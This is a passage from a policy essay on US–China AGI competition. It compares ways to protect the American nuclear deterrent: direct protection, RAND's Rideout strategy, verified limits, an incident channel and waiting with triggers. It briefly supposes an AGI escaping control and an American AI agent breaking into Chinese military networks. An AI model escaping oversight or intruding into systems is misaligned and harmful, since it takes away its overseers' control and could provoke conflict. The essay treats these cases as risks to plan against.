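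The navy could probably send extra submarines to sea within months if it had boats and crews ready. Fixing software might take months or years, and designing and building new submarines can take more than ten years. The quick measures aren't always the most useful. In the earlier example, China had about a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten submarines at sea. Sending four more to sea lowers the chance of losing them all to about 49 per cent. Making the original ten harder to find, so that China's chance of destroying each one falls from 95 to 80 per cent, lowers the chance of losing them all to about 11 per cent.

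Direct protection is useful whoever wins the race to AGI. A secure command network, for example, helps defend against both a Chinese AGI and ordinary Russian cyberattacks. China also has little reason to fear better encryption in American command posts, though it would have more reason to fear missile defences, which could help the United States block retaliation after a first strike. Dispersing weapons and delegating launch authority would bring the accident risks described earlier.

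To compare better protection of the deterrent with racing, suppose China has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI if the United States holds back, and a 10 per cent chance of losing control of any AGI it builds. Suppose also that if it keeps control, it has a 12 per cent chance of overcoming the American deterrent. The United States then faces about a 6.5 per cent chance of domination. Better protection that halved the deterrent's chance of failing would cut this to about 3.2 per cent, as would racing with a 70 per cent chance of victory. But if the winner of a race had a 10 per cent chance of losing control, racing would add a 7 per cent chance of an American AGI escaping, while lowering the chance of a Chinese AGI escaping by only 3 percentage points. Nobody knows whether better protection could halve the deterrent's chance of failing.

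Protecting the deterrent also reduces the benefit of racing. With these figures and no added risk of war, racing is worthwhile only if the deterrent's chance of failing is above the earlier break-even value of about 15 per cent. Racing would be worthwhile if that chance were 20 per cent, but not if better protection cut it to 10 per cent. Supporters of racing therefore have to show that it would still be worth its dangers after the government had taken the cheaper measures.

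Direct protection is limited because engineers can only prepare for attacks they can roughly imagine. In a fast takeoff, China might invent a new way to find submarines and use it before the United States could refit its fleet. Having several kinds of weapon and several ways to send an order helps, because a single invention is unlikely to defeat them all, but a superintelligence might still do so. Better submarines also would not stop drone swarms, propaganda or an AGI that had escaped Chinese control.

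### Staying close without racing

A country with AI almost as good as its rival's can notice a new threat sooner and respond faster. In an earlier example, a defender that took four years to notice and counter a two-year attack programme was vulnerable for two years. If such AI cut the four years to two, the defender would have no vulnerable period.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Michael Mazarr proposes a strategy in which the United States keeps investing in AI so that it never falls decisively behind, though he thinks falling that far behind is very unlikely. He also wants much better intelligence about Chinese progress, which he expects to become more important than reports on foreign armed forces.

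A country that only wants to stay close to its rival would do many of the same things as one that races, such as building data centres, using AI in its armed forces and protecting its models from theft. The two would act differently when speed conflicts with safety. If a new system fails a safety test, the country that wants to stay close can hold it back for three months and let its rival go ahead, while a country that has to finish first can't risk the delay. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner asks whether the free world can "maintain our preeminence over the authoritarian powers". Only one side can achieve that goal, whereas both can achieve the goal of staying within six months of the other.

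China may not see the difference, because it can photograph American data centres from space but can't easily see a laboratory decide to delay a release. The American policy it could see in November 2026 looked a lot like racing. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

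Mazarr suggests that the United States formally promise not to attack China's AI projects, be more open about its intentions, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that look like an attempt to subjugate others. He admits that promises alone won't solve the problem because there is too little trust. Actions that require a sacrifice would be more convincing, such as letting outsiders confirm that a laboratory had delayed a powerful system because it was unsafe.

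The United States could adopt this policy immediately because it is already at the frontier. But it might still lose control of an AGI, even one it built carefully. Staying close also works badly in a fast takeoff, when being six months behind could mean being hopelessly outmatched. And because AI capabilities are hard to measure, each government will want a safety margin, and if both try to stay a few months ahead, they will be racing.

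### RAND's AGI Rideout strategy

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that an all-out race is dangerous because each country expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack would not cripple it, and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. These measures are meant to deter a conflict over AI and leave American leaders with as many options as possible, however AGI develops.

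The strategy compares the transition to AGI to shooting rapids, where getting through alive is a large part of the task. Karl Mueller said in a September podcast from RAND (2026) that the government has only a limited ability to influence AI progress and can't see far ahead, so it should concentrate on keeping the boat upright. David Frelinger added that nobody has mapped the river, and a route that looks safe may have a large problem behind the next boulder.

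The word "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy. A country that could ride out a nuclear attack did not have to respond as soon as it saw one coming. In the 1950s, many people feared a disarming surprise attack. By the late 1960s, nuclear arsenals were much more likely to survive an attack, and both superpowers could be reasonably confident that the other couldn't disarm them. Mueller said crises then became less intense because leaders had more options. Frelinger described time as an asset and said the system had become more forgiving of mistakes.

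During the Cold War, the superpowers had a similar fear and made their weapons harder to destroy, which is encouraging for people who want to protect the deterrent without racing to AGI. But the change took about a decade, and in that time the superpowers also built huge numbers of new weapons and came close to war over Cuba in 1962. If AI created a comparable danger in a year or two, the United States would have to adapt much faster than it did then.

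Frelinger expects the transition to be uneven across uses of AI and possibly much longer than some people imagine. If he is right, the United States will have time to build countermeasures. The strategy is less suitable for a sudden intelligence explosion. It also relies on other policies to address much of the danger of losing control of AI, since it doesn't restrict the pace of AI development and Mueller says it focuses on avoiding international conflict.

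Resilience could also worry China, which might turn to missile strikes if it could no longer rely on sabotage. Mazarr would pair resilience with a promise not to attack Chinese AI, which would at least give China a reason to think the protection was defensive. He thinks the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could get away with a first strike, so he wants both the US and China to be hard to attack.

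These measures could appeal even to politicians who mainly want to beat China. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presents resilience and risk management as central to a competitive AI strategy.

### Could the two countries verify a limit?

An agreement to limit ASI projects, if it worked, would cover more dangers than any other option. It would make Chinese domination less likely, reduce the chance that either country loses control, and give both less reason to attack. Both countries would have to postpone or give up some benefits of advanced AI and accept intrusive inspections and the possibility of cheating. Negotiating the agreement would probably take years.

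Rendall and colleagues discuss proposals for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, an international regulator, and a single international project modelled partly on the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on that plan, and Rendall and colleagues say the AI proposals face some of the same obstacles.

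Rendall and colleagues question whether anyone could verify an agreement to limit AI training and whether governments would accept the monitoring it required. Inspectors who could tell what a data centre was training might also learn how to copy it or where to sabotage it. In the long run, they expect better algorithms to let people build ASI on widely available hardware. Suppose a treaty banned training above a certain amount of computing power, and better algorithms halved the amount needed every year. After ten years, someone could get the same result with about a thousandth of the computing power, and inspectors would have far more places to check.

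Imperfect inspections could still be useful. In the earlier trust dilemma where mutual restraint is worth 3, the United States should hold back only if China is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If inspectors had an 80 per cent chance of catching a secret Chinese project early enough for the United States to race on equal terms, that threshold would fall to about 17 per cent. Discovering the project only in the last weeks of an intelligence explosion would be almost useless. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help monitor agreements, though both countries would have to trust the AI doing the monitoring.

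Some cooperation needs no inspections. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think countries should likewise share ways to align AI, since no country wants its rival to lose control of ASI. Sharing them would weaken the separate argument that the United States must race because China would be careless, but it wouldn't protect the deterrent. It could also speed up Chinese deployment.

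### What the US–China dialogue covers so far

In late September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean the two countries agreed to discuss limits on ASI.

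The announcement also gave no starting date for the incident channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each country would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says that both governments would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thinks one likely case would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country.

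The talks had made modest progress by 20 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet, quotes Bessent as saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said they were still setting up the incident channel. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI. The Chinese statement quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is vaguer and refers only to ensuring that AI "remains under human control". It was unclear whether the formal round of talks due by November had taken place.

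None of this limits the development of AGI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation that could control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former American official, thinks the September summit may already have achieved close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December and may go further then.

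An incident channel would be cheap and might prevent a war. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese military network, a quick warning could help persuade Beijing that the United States had not ordered an attack. But neither the channel nor the agreement on human involvement would protect American submarines. A Chinese commander could use AI to find the submarines and then personally order a strike without breaking that agreement.

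### Waiting with triggers

The United States could also hold back for now and decide in advance what would make it speed up. One trigger might be an American exercise in which AI repeatedly found submarines on patrol, or a simulated cyberattack that disabled part of NC3. Another might be China putting large numbers of interceptors into orbit or taking over a leading AI company. A third might be signs of a fast takeoff, such as AI doing nearly all AI research, with major advances arriving every few weeks.

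Deciding when to start racing would be as hard as deciding when to attack a rival's AI projects, a difficulty Mazarr also raises, but a mistake would be less serious. A government that sped up too early could slow down again, although China might not, whereas a government couldn't undo the bombing of a data centre.

Even a good warning system could produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a real danger has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a given year. The system would detect it 80 per cent of the time, and has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year without one. Only about 30 per cent of alarms would then be correct. The government should therefore respond first with easily reversible steps, such as sending more submarines to sea or asking China for an explanation, and require stronger evidence before racing. AI companies would benefit if the government decided to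 race, so they shouldn't judge whether a trigger has been met.

For gradual threats, whether a response to a trigger would come too late depends on how quickly the United States could react. In the earlier example, China advances twice as fast as the United States to close a seven-month American lead. If the United States took three months to notice and two more to match China's pace, it would still be two months ahead. If it took ten months altogether, it would be three months behind. It could shorten the delay by building power stations and data centres in advance and improving security at its laboratories. But preparations on that scale would be expensive, and China would see them as racing.

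The objection is much harder to answer in a fast takeoff, because nobody could build data centres in a few weeks. But as long as the United States is ahead, the first signs would probably appear in American laboratories, giving the government some warning before China reached the same point. Abrupt progress would also make AI unusually hard to control, so this would be a very dangerous time to start rushing. Signs of a fast takeoff might be a better reason to put more submarines to sea and contact Beijing than to race.

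Some threats, such as an unannounced Chinese improvement in analysing sonar recordings, would not set off any trigger. Waiting for a trigger is therefore a poor substitute for protecting the deterrent in advance, though a government could easily do both.

### How the options compare

The table applies the three conditions of insurance to the danger that a rival's AGI defeats the American deterrent. A government could combine most of these options, but it couldn't race to AGI while keeping an agreement not to race.

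| Option | Does it pay out when needed? | Is the premium small and bounded? | Does it avoid making the loss more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing to AGI | Only if the United States wins, keeps control and uses its lead to remove the danger | No. It could include losing control of AI or a nuclear war | No. China may speed up or attack |
| Protecting the deterrent directly | Yes against foreseeable attacks, whoever reaches AGI first. Not against unknown methods or ways around the deterrent | Mostly. New submarines are expensive, but the cost is mainly money | Mostly. Missile defence, dispersal and delegation are exceptions |
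| Staying close without racing | Yes if progress is gradual. Probably not in a fast takeoff | Partly. A careful programme could still lose control | Partly. China may mistake it for racing |
| AGI Rideout | Yes if there is time to adapt. Weaker in a fast takeoff | Mostly. It adds little danger, but does not slow risky AI development | Mostly. China may worry if it can no longer sabotage American projects |
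| Verified limits on ASI | Yes if both countries comply or inspectors catch cheating early | Uncertain. It delays some benefits and exposes secrets | Yes if inspections work. Undetected cheating could leave the United States behind |
| Incident channel and dialogue | No for a deliberate disarming strike. They may prevent an accidental war | Yes | Yes, unless they create false confidence |
| Waiting with triggers | Only if warning comes early enough to act | Yes at first. The cost rises if a trigger leads to racing | Mostly. A false alarm could start a race |
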